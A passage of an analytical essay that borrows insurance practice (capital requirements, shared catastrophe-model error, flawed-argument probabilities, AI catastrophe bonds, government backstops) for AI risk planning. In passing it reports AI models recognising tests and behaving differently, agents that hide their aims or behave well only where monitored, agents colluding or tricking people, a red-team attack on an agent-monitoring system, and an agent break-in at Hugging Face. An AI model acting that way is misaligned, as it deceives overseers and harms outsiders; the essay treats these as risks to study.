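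*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before those standards are set. Until then, they can mostly check whether each company follows its own rules. The commitments are also voluntary. An insurer's validator has a firmer starting point because the law sets both the 99.5% standard and the duty to cover all material risks.

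Even without an agreed standard, an auditor could start by asking a company's directors to name the most serious danger their tests omit and to say what they changed because of it.

### Paying for a loss and preventing it

Extra capital gives an insurer a reason to reduce its exposure to floods, though it does not prevent them. If investors want a 5% annual return, the $200 million flood adjustment costs $10 million a year. An insurer that could avoid that cost by spending $4 million on reinsurance or turning away some riverside customers would probably do so. An AI laboratory that had to hold $10 billion against harm to outsiders would have a similar reason to spend on prevention.

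A capital requirement works for harms that money can repair and that the laboratory could afford. Hugging Face could in principle recover the cost of a break-in. No company could hold enough capital to cover a permanent loss of control, and there might be nobody left who could claim. Even for a smaller disaster, such as an engineered disease that killed 10,000 people, compensation would be a poor substitute for prevention. The requirement might make matters worse if a laboratory treated meeting it as permission to proceed.

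For such scenarios, the more useful British safeguard is the requirement about how a firm does business, because a restriction takes effect before the loss. But there is no obvious way to decide how strict it should be. The limit of 20 agents in the earlier example was arbitrary, unlike the $200 million flood adjustment, which came from a calculation.

A laboratory can sometimes calculate a limit from its response time. Suppose it needs six hours to detect and stop misbehaving agents, each agent could misuse one outside account an hour, and the laboratory judges that it could repair the damage to 30 accounts. It should then let at most five agents hold passwords at once. Halving the response time would allow ten. The laboratory doesn't need to know the probability of misbehaviour, but it does need to know how fast the harm could spread and how much of it could be reversed. Nobody can supply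 those figures for a gradual loss of human influence, and for self-improving systems they might change faster than the laboratory could update the limit.

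## Errors that everyone shares and the chance that the model is wrong

Supervisors mostly apply capital rules to one firm at a time, so they can miss an error that many firms share. Suppose 20 insurers rely on catastrophe models, and each model has a 10% chance of badly underestimating the next big disaster. If all 20 use the same model, there is a 10% chance that they all underestimate the loss. If half of them switch to another model with unrelated errors, that chance falls to 1%, though there is now an 18% chance that ten of them underestimate it. The average number of mistaken insurers is two either way, but if only ten fail, the ten healthy insurers can take on their customers.

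### Two vendors and a simulated market

Insurers in Bermuda, a major reinsurance centre, have come to rely on fewer vendors' models. In 2011, 39% of the insurers its regulator surveyed used one vendor's model and 21% used three, according to figures reproduced in *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019). The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025) puts the share using one vendor at 87%, with 50% using only AIR and 37% only RMS. The rest used both. These percentages seem to come from about 30 firms, so one firm changing its software would move them by about three points. But the share of insurers with licences for both models also fell, from 62% in 2020 to 35%. About 41% of insurers had built a model of their own, which gives some protection against errors in the vendors' models.

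Heinrich and colleagues simulated a market of insurers and reinsurers that used between one and four risk models. The models were equally accurate overall, but each underestimated disasters in a different region. The team ran the simulation 400 times for each number of models, with the same disasters in each set of runs, and counted the events that bankrupted more than 10% of firms.

| Risk models in the market | Mass bankruptcies, standard safety margin | Mass bankruptcies, half that margin |
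|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | 22,486 |
| Two | 3,013 | 16,137 |
| Three | 1,981 | 12,419 |
| Four | 1,561 | 10,323 |

In this simulation, going from one model to four with the standard margin cut mass bankruptcies by 63%. Keeping one model and doubling the margin cut them by 81%, so the added caution helped more than the added models.

The simulation's design also favours diversity, because no two of its models make the same mistake. Real vendors fit their models to many of the same past disasters and can leave out the same things. In 2011, an insurer that licensed every widely available model of Japanese earthquakes would still have had no estimate of tsunami damage.

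Using several models also costs money. Dickie Whitaker, who runs the open-source modelling platform Oasis, said the cost of getting several models approved under European rules had discouraged insurers from adopting more (Cundy, *Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study*). The EU's insurance regulator rejected the criticism, saying supervisors should care about the quality of models as well as their number. Britain's PRA looks for insurers that depend too much on one vendor by including other vendors' models in its stress tests.

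### How an error spreads through an industry

Firms can share errors even if they use models from different vendors. *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a 2015 white paper by the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, describes five sources of such errors. Its authors came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the insurer Amlin and many other firms, including AIR and RMS.

| Source | How firms come to share an error |
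|---|---|
| Data | They fill in missing details with the same averages |
| Model | Their models use the same weak science or omit the same losses |
| Process | Teams with similar training adjust and check results in similar ways |
| Organisation | Competition, regulation and fear of blame push them towards the models their rivals use |
| Behaviour | People trust automatic results and check mainly the surprising ones |

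The paper's example of an omitted loss is the 2011 Thai floods. Thailand made about a quarter of the world's hard drives, and companies elsewhere lost income when their Thai suppliers closed. Catastrophe models did not count that kind of loss, so even a good model of Thai floods would have underestimated the losses.

Selective checking can push a whole industry's estimates in one direction. For example, a market's models might contain 100 errors that overstate risk and 100 that understate it. Underwriters who want to sell policies investigate results that look too high, so they might correct 80 of the overstatements but only 20 of the understatements. They would then have fixed half the errors, but 80 of the remaining 100 would understate risk. JP Morgan had a similar problem in 2012, when a spreadsheet formula halved the volatility in a risk model while managers were hoping for a lower risk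 figure.

Sensible decisions can also make firms more alike. An insurer that spreads its business over many regions is less likely to fail, but if all insurers spread it in the same way, one bad estimate can hurt them all. Researchers have described this pattern among banks in the 2008 financial crisis, but the Working Party considers its importance for insurance an open question. Independent validation might not help much if the validators trained on the same vendor's software.

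### A score out of 100

The white paper includes a scorecard that an insurer can use to judge how much its own modelling adds to the shared risk. The insurer rates itself from 0 (best) to 5 (worst) on ten factors, multiplies each rating by a weight, adds the results and divides by five. The worst possible score is 100. The ratings below are for the paper's fictional insurer in two successive years.

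| Factor | What earns a bad rating | Weight | Year 0 | Year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Little of the data is first-hand | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Data granularity | The data are less detailed than the model needs | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Model diversity | One model dominates the results | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Model shopping | The firm chooses models for price or acceptance, not quality | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Model market | There are fewer than three suppliers | 11 | 5 | 3 |
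| Autopilot | Results arrive too often for anyone to review them | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Asymmetric error checking | Normal-looking decisions seldom get a careful check | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Control of the process | Documentation and oversight are poor | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Risk diversification | One risk dominates the portfolio | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Market competition | Prices can fall over 30% below the technical price | 14 | 3 | 3 |

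The insurer's score improves from 61.6 to 57.8. The arrival of new model suppliers lowers it by 4.4 points, but the insurer also concentrates its business on fewer risks, which raises it by 2.8.

For model diversity, the insurer calculates how evenly it relies on its n models. If x₁, x₂ and so on are their shares of influence, the measure is

evenness = −(x₁ ln x₁ + x₂ ln x₂ + …) / ln n

Evenness runs from 0, when one model has all the influence, to 1, when all have equal influence. The fictional insurer uses three models, one with five times the influence of each of the others, so the shares are 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7. The evenness is 0.72, which gives a rating of 3.

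Evenness is a poor measure of shared error. An insurer that relies equally on two models gets the best possible rating, even if all its competitors use the same two. An insurer with four models, one of which has 70% of the influence, has an evenness of only 0.68. The model market factor corrects for this a little by counting suppliers. The weights are also uncertain, because there were too few past failures to fit them to. They come instead from a structured survey of experts, computer simulations and a pilot study of underwriters.

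The Working Party advises against using the score to compare or regulate firms, because firms would learn to game it. In *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2015), co-author Anders Sandberg treats the score as less important than the problems a firm finds while calculating it. The score is probably best used to find those problems.

### When the argument behind an estimate is flawed

Sandberg had earlier worked on a more general problem, which is how far to trust a very low probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

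P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is P(X | A). If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is, then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

This is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a more precise version of the original calculation would barely change the total. The paper's example uses 1 in 1,000 for both unknown numbers, which gives about 1 in a million.

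In most fields, the chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they have strong reasons to be careful.

An argument can fail because its background theory, its model or its arithmetic is wrong. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, which an insurer would call an unmodelled peril. They predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15.

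Nuclear power offers a rough check on very low probability estimates. The Working Party compares a modelled chance of meltdown of about one in a million per reactor per year with the record of three major accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000. The observed rate is 200 times the modelled one, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because the modelled figure comes from a review of advanced designs and the accidents happened at older plants.

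The formula matters much less for moderate probabilities. Suppose an insurer's model estimates a 0.5% yearly chance of ruin. If there is a 5% chance that the model is badly wrong, and the chance of ruin is 3% in that case, the overall yearly chance of ruin is 0.625%, or 1 in 160 instead of 1 in 200. The difference is worth knowing but doesn't justify discarding the model.

### Guessing the second term

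Critics can fairly object that the 1 in 100 in the example has no basis. Changing it to one in a million would lower the total to two in a billion, barely above the report's figure. The total therefore depends almost entirely on a number nobody can look up.

Ord and colleagues deal with this by working backwards from the largest risk people would accept. They applied this to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Anyone who calls the collider safe then has to explain why the chance of disaster given a flaw is that low.

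A physicist could answer that a mistake in a safety argument doesn't make a machine dangerous. An earlier collider in New York ran for five years before two researchers noticed a flaw in its safety case. The case had relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, which is weak evidence because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Repairing the argument lowered the estimate. The original analysis had put one of the risks below two in a billion per year, and the corrected figure for accelerators was below one in a trillion.

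Adding an independent argument can also reduce the second term. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had three arguments: black holes should evaporate, those that didn't should keep an electric charge that makes them easy for stars to capture, and any that could destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The collider could be dangerous only if all three failed.

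A broader objection is that the same reasoning could inflate any risk. There is some chance that physics is wrong and that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, so perhaps nobody should drop pencils. The authors reply that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel. This works for pencils but less well where someone has proposed a vague mechanism, because people then have to judge how plausible it is without help from the formula.

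The formula can also lower an estimate. Suppose an argument puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the chance of catastrophe would be 1%. The overall chance is then 8.2%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worry about tiny probabilities is irrelevant to AI, because people who warn of disaster claim probabilities that are far from tiny. If so, the formula is most useful for checking claims that an AI system is almost certainly safe.

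Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could be flawed. But even if it had only a 10% chance of being right, the risk estimate in their example would still rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### Effort follows the models

A model also affects where people look for errors. In a 2014 article for Carrier Management, Prateek Chhabra of the Hanover Insurance Group wrote that insurers put significant resources into improving data and assumptions for the perils they already model. He thought this was appropriate for most companies, since those perils usually cause the largest losses. But he added that other perils that may be significant get inadequate treatment, partly because building a method from scratch looks daunting. He recommended making rough estimates for these perils, then doing more work on the ones that turn out to matter.

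Vendors reinforce the pattern by asking customers what to improve. According to the Working Party, customers name the places and perils where they already do business. The vendors improve those models, which makes that business easier to price, and insurers have little reason to ask for anything else.

Both accounts are judgements by people in the industry and include no spending figures. The Bermuda survey suggests that the neglect is limited. Vendor models could handle 88% of the catastrophe exposure that insurers there had taken on, but the insurers modelled 99% of it, often using their own software for the rest. However, these figures come from the insurers' own filings, so they probably wouldn't reveal a peril the insurers had overlooked.

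### What AI developers have in common

An AI developer that releases a model because tests found no dangerous ability is also relying on an argument that could be flawed. If there is a 5% chance that the tests missed such an ability, and a 1% chance of serious harm if they did, this possibility alone adds a 1 in 2,000 risk of serious harm. Developers that use the same tests could all miss the same ability.

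AI developers' lists of threats overlap a great deal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve developers. According to its table, eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, at least ten cover cyberattacks, and six cover automated AI research or self-improvement. Only three name misalignment or loss of control, and two name manipulation.

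Every developer should list biological weapons if they are among the gravest dangers, so the overlap is not itself a mistake. The problem is that all the lists in the table omit harm to an outside company during a test, which Hugging Face suffered the following July.

The evidence about tests is less complete, because developers keep many of them private. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework according to which common public benchmarks make models easy to compare, but few of them target the most serious risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models are increasingly likely to recognise a test and behave differently during it. This could affect many developers' tests at once.

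*Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image generators, warns that many developers may come to treat a single ranking as their only reference point. This concern is plausible, but the study doesn't measure it. METR also found differences between the policies, including in how heavily they rely on numerical benchmarks. AI developers clearly share a list of threats and probably share some weaknesses in testing, but nobody has shown that their tests are as concentrated as Bermuda's catastrophe models.

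Outside evaluators could become another shared weakness. METR has examined systems at four of the largest developers. If most companies hire the same one or two evaluators, anything those evaluators overlook will go unnoticed across the industry.

### What a different method would cost

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows that how much protection several safeguards give depends heavily on whether they fail together. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion when their failures are independent, but 10% when they always fail together.

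They then judged whether each of seven techniques for making AI systems safe would fail under seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. The three cheapest techniques, which train a model on ratings from people, ratings from another AI, or guidance from a weaker supervisor, were all vulnerable to the same five conditions. Two techniques had fewer weaknesses but were much more expensive, so a company that adopted either might fall behind its competitors. One has people break every task into small parts, and the other replaces AI agents with a system that only explains and predicts.

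These ratings are two researchers' tentative judgements about training methods rather than tests. But some different ways of testing look practical. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes tests in which evaluators give an AI a few realistic tasks, help it past irrelevant obstacles and read the records of what it did. The evaluators can notice things that automatic scoring misses, but the small sample and lack of a single score make it harder to compare models.

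Common standards make comparison easier, but they can also discourage other approaches. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for reporting AI tests, acknowledges that the format could crowd out alternatives and entrench one view of what a complete evaluation contains.

Different teams can also make the same mistakes, so hiring a second team doesn't guarantee an independent check. The insurance white paper cites an experiment in which programmers independently wrote the same software and still made similar errors in the same places.

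A developer can measure how often two tests miss the same faults by planting 100 known faults in a model and running both tests. Suppose its current test misses 20 of them. A similar test misses 15, including 12 of those 20, so adding it would catch eight more faults. A very different test misses 40, including only eight of those 20, so adding it would catch 12 more. The different test would therefore be worth up to one and a half times the price of the similar one, although it is much worse on its own. The exercise measures overlap only for faults that someone thought to plant.

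## Whether the analogy with insurance holds

The case for borrowing from insurers has three premises:

1. Poorly specified AI scenarios stand to AI risk assessment as unmodelled perils stand to catastrophe models.
2. Insurers who use loadings, exclusions, scenarios and capital rules make better decisions than insurers who treat omitted perils as zero.
3. The conditions that make those practices work are also present for AI.

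If all three premises are true, people who allocate safety effort should adopt the practices. This conclusion is about planning, so it doesn't depend on whether AI companies can buy insurance. An insurer might refuse to cover loss of control at any price, but a laboratory could still learn from a reverse stress test. Most writing on insurance and AI is about buying cover, but it contains much of the evidence about premises 2 and 3.

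### How far AI scenarios resemble missing floods

An insurer whose model omits a river flood usually knows a lot about the river. It has a map of the insured buildings, someone has probably recorded an earlier flood, and the river will behave much the same next year. A laboratory worried about secret cooperation between its agents has much less information. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main difficulty comes before estimating probabilities, because analysts cannot list the disasters whose probabilities they need, and that the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience makes this worse.

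AI also changes much faster than a river. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task an AI agent can finish alone doubles about every four months, or grows eightfold in a year. Claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. With a one-year delay, an insurer would be pricing cover for today's agents using the mistakes of agents that could finish tasks only an eighth as long.

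An AI system may also behave differently because someone is testing it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found. Hurricanes don't do this.

Cyber insurers have some experience with risks that shift, since software changes constantly and hackers adapt to defences. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that they have begun to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a long yearly questionnaire. They have also agreed on some lasting requirements, such as multi-factor authentication. Trout adds that people can stress-test a live AI system cheaply, which they could not do with a nuclear reactor. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but the point about testing is fair.

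Testing AI models helps more with some scenarios than with others. Whether a model recognises a test hardly matters when estimating the cost of a provider outage, but it matters a great deal for misaligned agents acting in secret, because an agent that hides its aims could pass a thousand tests. For gradual loss of human influence, there may be nothing to test.

Unmodelled perils can later be modelled. Bloomberg's *Cat Bonds Linked to Wildfires Lose 'Once Untouchable' Status* (2025) reports that investors bought more than $5 billion of bonds with some wildfire exposure that year, though a few years earlier people in the market had thought wildfire too difficult to model. But modellers could study one fire season after another, and wildfires were not changing as fast as AI systems, which become eight times as capable each year.

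Premise 1 is therefore roughly true of outages and cyberattacks, but doubtful for the scenarios that worry safety researchers most. This is most damaging to practices that extrapolate from past losses, such as the formula for events not in data. Described scenarios are less affected, because a laboratory can estimate the damage from what its agents can reach today and repeat the estimate next month. Temporary limits with a deadline also remain useful, but a year would be too long, though it might be reasonable for building a flood model.

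### Insurers' record with four catastrophes

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews how well insurers have priced catastrophes. The main measure is the loss ratio (claims divided by premiums), and insurers typically aim for 40–60%. Trout treats a ratio above 90% as a sign of underpricing or unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40% as a sign of possible overpricing.

| Risk | Main evidence | Trout's verdict |
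|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | A loss ratio of 32.4% in 2017, despite two major attacks | Priced fairly well |
| Pandemic | Life insurers coped with COVID-19, but property and cyber insurers had large unexpected losses | Mixed |
| Nuclear accident | Premiums implied one serious accident in 400 reactor-years, when an official study said one in 20,000 | Priced well |
| Terrorism | Before September 2001, most American insurers charged nothing for it | Not foreseen |

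Trout concludes that insurers are competent with known unknowns (risks they recognise but cannot quantify) but fail ruinously with unknown unknowns. Other institutions may have been no better at foreseeing those surprises.

The evidence from cyber insurance is weaker than it looks. By Trout's own thresholds, a loss ratio of 32.4% suggests that insurers charged too much. The ratio also leaves out nearly half of the $3 billion that Trout gives for insured losses from NotPetya, because that part was Merck's claim on its property insurers. Loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to criminals exploiting the rush to remote work during the pandemic, and counts it as a failure to foresee pandemics. That may be correct, but moving the bad years into another category is bound to make cyber pricing look better.

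The nuclear case is more impressive. A 1981 study calculated the accident rate implied by insurers' premiums, which was 50 times the official estimate, and a 1992 study of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. However, premiums include a charge for risk, so insurers may have expected a lower rate than their prices implied. The result also depends on what counts as an accident. The 1992 study counted damage to reactor cores. If only major accidents count, there has been about one per 5,000 reactor-years, which makes the official estimate four times too low and the insurers' more than twelve times too high. Insurers could also price this cover without knowing how bad the worst accident would be, because their policies had limits.

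Insurers knew about both perils beforehand, so the two failures don't really involve unknown unknowns. Terrorists had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars before 2001, and American insurers had hardly reacted. ISO had drafted a virus exclusion fourteen years before COVID-19. But insurers missed how large an attack could be, how long governments would keep businesses closed, and what their own policies said.

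This weakens Trout's conclusion but supports premise 2, because these perils were unmodelled in the ordinary sense and many insurers had in effect treated the risk as zero. That proved expensive, and after the 2001 attacks they overcorrected, or at least raised prices very suddenly. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover.

The pandemic offers the best comparison for judging whether naming a risk improved later pricing, since life insurers had modelled pandemics and property insurers mostly had not. But COVID-19 killed mainly older people, who tend to have less life insurance, so life insurers may also have been lucky. Terrorism models appeared after 2001, and underwriters told researchers that the models were very uncertain but better than nothing. There has been no certified attack since, so insurers can't use claims to check whether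 their prices are right. In nuclear insurance, surcharges based on inspections correlate with regulators' reports on the same plants, so insurers can apparently tell safer sites from more dangerous ones.

The four cases support a modest version of premise 2, that zero is a bad estimate for a peril someone can name. They do not show that the figures insurers use instead are accurate. The cases therefore give an AI laboratory a reason to list the scenarios it has left out and estimate what they could damage, as Lloyd's does with its open entries, but much less reason to adopt any particular loading, such as reserving 10% of a safety budget.

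### A loss with no following year

Premise 3 faces a more serious objection. If the coastal insurer underestimates floods, its policy limits cap what it owes and its reinsurers pay part of the claims. Premiums from places that didn't flood help cover the rest, and the insurer can raise its prices in January. If it fails anyway, other insurers take its customers. The traditional criteria for an insurable risk, which Leung and colleagues condense from a 1982 list by Berliner, include a limit on the largest possible loss and a premium acceptable to both sides. A permanent, worldwide loss of control over AI would have no such limit, and it would leave no unaffected region to help cover the losses and no chance to adjust prices afterwards.

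Insurers learned from Hurricane Andrew because most of them survived it. *Warning shots a theory*, a 2026 forum post, argues that people who compare AI with other dangers are using the wrong reference class. Politicians could usually wait for a first disaster before acting on those other dangers, but a single AI incident could kill everyone, and a smaller one might not come first. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, goes further, arguing that any disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker AI than the kind that could kill everyone.

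If that is right, people could study every survivable incident and still be unprepared. The claim seems too strong as a general rule, since some lessons should carry over. The Hugging Face break-in showed that staff can see a warning and let a test continue, and that weakness would matter at least as much with a more capable system. But incidents may not teach people enough in time.

One reply is that most AI failure scenarios are survivable. After an outage, a theft or a break-in, people are still there to pay for the loss and learn from it, so premise 3 can hold for these cases even if it fails for extinction. This is true, but it means that insurance practice has least to offer on extinction, where the stakes are highest.

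Another reply is that companies could be made to pay for smaller harms that accompany the uninsurable ones. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but think covering correlated risks may help control the risk of it. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed doing this through punitive damages. Suppose an AI agent causes $100 million of damage, and a court decides that the same carelessness had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion loss. That loss has an expected value of $10 billion, so the court would order the company to pay $10.1 billion in total. A company that expected such rulings would have a reason to be careful.

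*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that correlates might be hard to find. Courts would also have to guess the one-in-10,000 figure. A company could also reduce visible accidents without reducing the underlying danger, for instance by training its agents to behave well wherever they are monitored.

Despite this objection, insurers' practices that take effect before the harm still apply to AI. A laboratory can give up an activity, limit how many agents hold passwords, or start from a catastrophe and ask what could cause it. Holding money to pay for damage doesn't carry over, nor does setting a rough figure and correcting it after the next loss. Since the laboratory can't rely on that correction, it should set its limits more cautiously than an insurer would.

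### How much private insurers could bear

In insurance, a loss of a few hundred million dollars can count as a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues judge that AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. They think private markets could hardly insure larger "societal-scale risks", such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or a biological weapons attack. For comparison, they put direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone.

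Insurers have paid more than the low tens of billions before. The 2001 attacks cost them about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and the Los Angeles wildfires about $40 billion. The proposed boundary therefore seems to depend more on how much capital they would risk on something they can't model than on how much they have. It could rise if they learned to model AI losses, or fall after one large unexpected loss.

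A single AI company can buy far less. Trout's conversations with insurers suggested that a few might sell a developer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the limit. Cover of $300 million would then cost $18–30 million a year, enough to fund one full payout every 10 to 17 years. Trout expects the market would fail to supply cover much beyond $500 million. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* that Anthropic warned investors that its potential risks are bigger than the insurance industry.

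AI companies could also insure one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, like the one American nuclear operators have. It would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. A proposal in Lawfare would instead make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay. If a company caused $50 billion of harm and could pay only $20 billion, its competitors would owe the other $30 billion. This would give the companies a reason to monitor one another.

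Both ideas would help with incentives more than with spreading risk. A mutual with five members is a very small pool, and its members may make the same mistakes. A disaster that bankrupted one AI company would probably make it harder for the others to raise money just when they had to pay.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes raising the money from investors instead. A developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells investors a bond for, say, $400 million and keeps the money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon. If the bond ends without a disaster of the kind defined in its terms, the investors get their money back. If such a disaster happens, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage.

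Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year. They add four to six times this because the risk is novel and uncertain, which gives a coupon of 10–14%. At 12%, the developer would pay $48 million a year on a $400 million bond, for cover with an expected payout of $8 million a year. Nobody can check the 2%, but the margin is wide enough that investors would break even if they lost everything about once in eight years. Reti and Weil suggest that five leading developers might each pay about $10 million a year, which would support bonds worth $350–500 million in total.

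That is small for this market. The rating agency KBRA reports that total catastrophe bond sales exceeded $25 billion in 2025. But demand for an AI bond is uncertain, partly because an AI disaster would probably also hurt technology shares, whereas an earthquake usually has little effect on an investor's other holdings. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this by betting against technology stocks. The nearest existing product is the cyber bond. Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026) found that insurers had issued none of the usual kind so far that year, because ordinary reinsurance had become cheaper.

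The bond needs a rule for when to pay, called a trigger. Reti and Weil consider three:

| Trigger | When the bond pays | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Court award | A court orders the developer to pay damages | Victims and investors may wait a long time |
| Measured event | For example, an AI gains access to more than a set amount of resources | It is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe |
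| Industry losses | Losses from AI across all developers pass a set total | Careful developers share the cost of careless ones |

They suggest combining triggers, so that a measured event moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it.

Commenters at AI Frontiers, which published the proposal, suspected that the trigger was the hard part. One asked whether an AI controls resources that are in a person's name, and what happens if it tricks a human into helping or cooperates with AIs from other laboratories. The Hugging Face break-in raises similar problems, because hundreds of agents took part and it is unclear what the stolen credentials were worth. Lawyers could probably write a clause to cover that incident now that it has happened, but writing one for an incident nobody has described is much harder. A measured trigger is therefore likely to leave out unmodelled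 scenarios, as a model does.

Another reader objected that the catastrophes people fear most would leave no courts, measurements or industry. This means the bond could not compensate anyone for such events. Reti and Weil could answer that their proposal also aims at prevention. The coupon would rise or fall with an independent index of each developer's safety practices, which they expect to reduce even the risk of extinction. For the worst cases, then, the bond's value depends entirely on the index. If the evaluators overlook a scenario, a developer can ignore it without paying more.

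The bond's price would give people who divide safety effort only a poor estimate of the probability of a disaster. Most of a 12% coupon pays investors for uncertainty. The price also covers every disaster that meets the trigger, so it wouldn't show which scenario investors were worried about. Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds, the risk was probably higher than developers had assumed. It might also mean that investors didn't understand the trigger. Trout and colleagues doubt that bond prices would reveal much, because AI companies know far more about the risk than investors do.

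### Government as insurer of last resort

A government that would rescue the victims of an AI disaster already carries the risk, even if it has not promised to pay. American nuclear law makes this arrangement explicit. According to Trout and colleagues, private insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from an accident, nuclear operators together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest, which would be about $6.5 billion for a $20 billion accident. Trout and colleagues would like something similar for AI. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) also leaves strictly uninsurable risks to government and does not claim that insurance can fully replace regulation.

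Companies may take more risks when someone else will pay for the losses. The terrorism backstop charges insurers nothing in advance, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has had this effect. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government charge AI companies a fee based on the risk they create. The fee could discourage risk-taking even if a disaster would leave nobody to compensate, because companies would pay it beforehand and could lower it by becoming safer.

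Officials would still have to set the fee. If they put the yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss at one in 10,000, the fee would be $1 billion a year, but at one in 1,000 it would be $10 billion. The proposal moves the job of estimating that probability from insurers to the government, which may have better information, such as classified tests of AI models, but has no record of past losses either.

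The fees would then pay for research to reduce the uninsurable risks, through a matching formula called quadratic financing. Under the basic formula, a project receives

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the amounts that different companies contribute. If four companies each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million, of which the fund adds $12 million. If one company gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million and the fund adds nothing. The formula rewards research that several companies consider useful, which suits work that none of them would pay for alone. But it would probably send little money to a scenario that no company has thought of, or that they would all prefer to ignore.

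Governments can also collect estimates without paying for any losses. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose an AI version of the Treasury's yearly terrorism exercise. At least 90% of the relevant insurers have responded to that exercise, and the whole terrorism programme costs only $4–7 million a year to run. They concede that AI disasters might be global and set off further disasters, so the exercise might need to grow until it barely resembled the original. Insurers would also count mainly insured losses, which would be a small part of the harm from an engineered disease. Described scenarios would still be useful, though, even if every private insurer excluded AI.

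### Solvency and the public interest

An insurer that follows all these practices perfectly is still trying to protect itself. The coastal insurer has $600 million of capital, so its owners lose $600 million in either a $5 billion flood or a $50 billion flood, even though the second is ten times worse for everyone else. An AI laboratory would similarly overlook the harm to others if it counted only the harm that could bankrupt it when deciding how much to spend on safety.

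Protecting a firm can also conflict with preventing harm. Trout notes that after some cyberattacks, insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because the findings could be used as evidence of negligence in a lawsuit. This made the customer less likely to learn how to prevent the next attack. An AI laboratory could respond to the threat of liability in the same way, so Trout favours disclosure rules and clearer liability.

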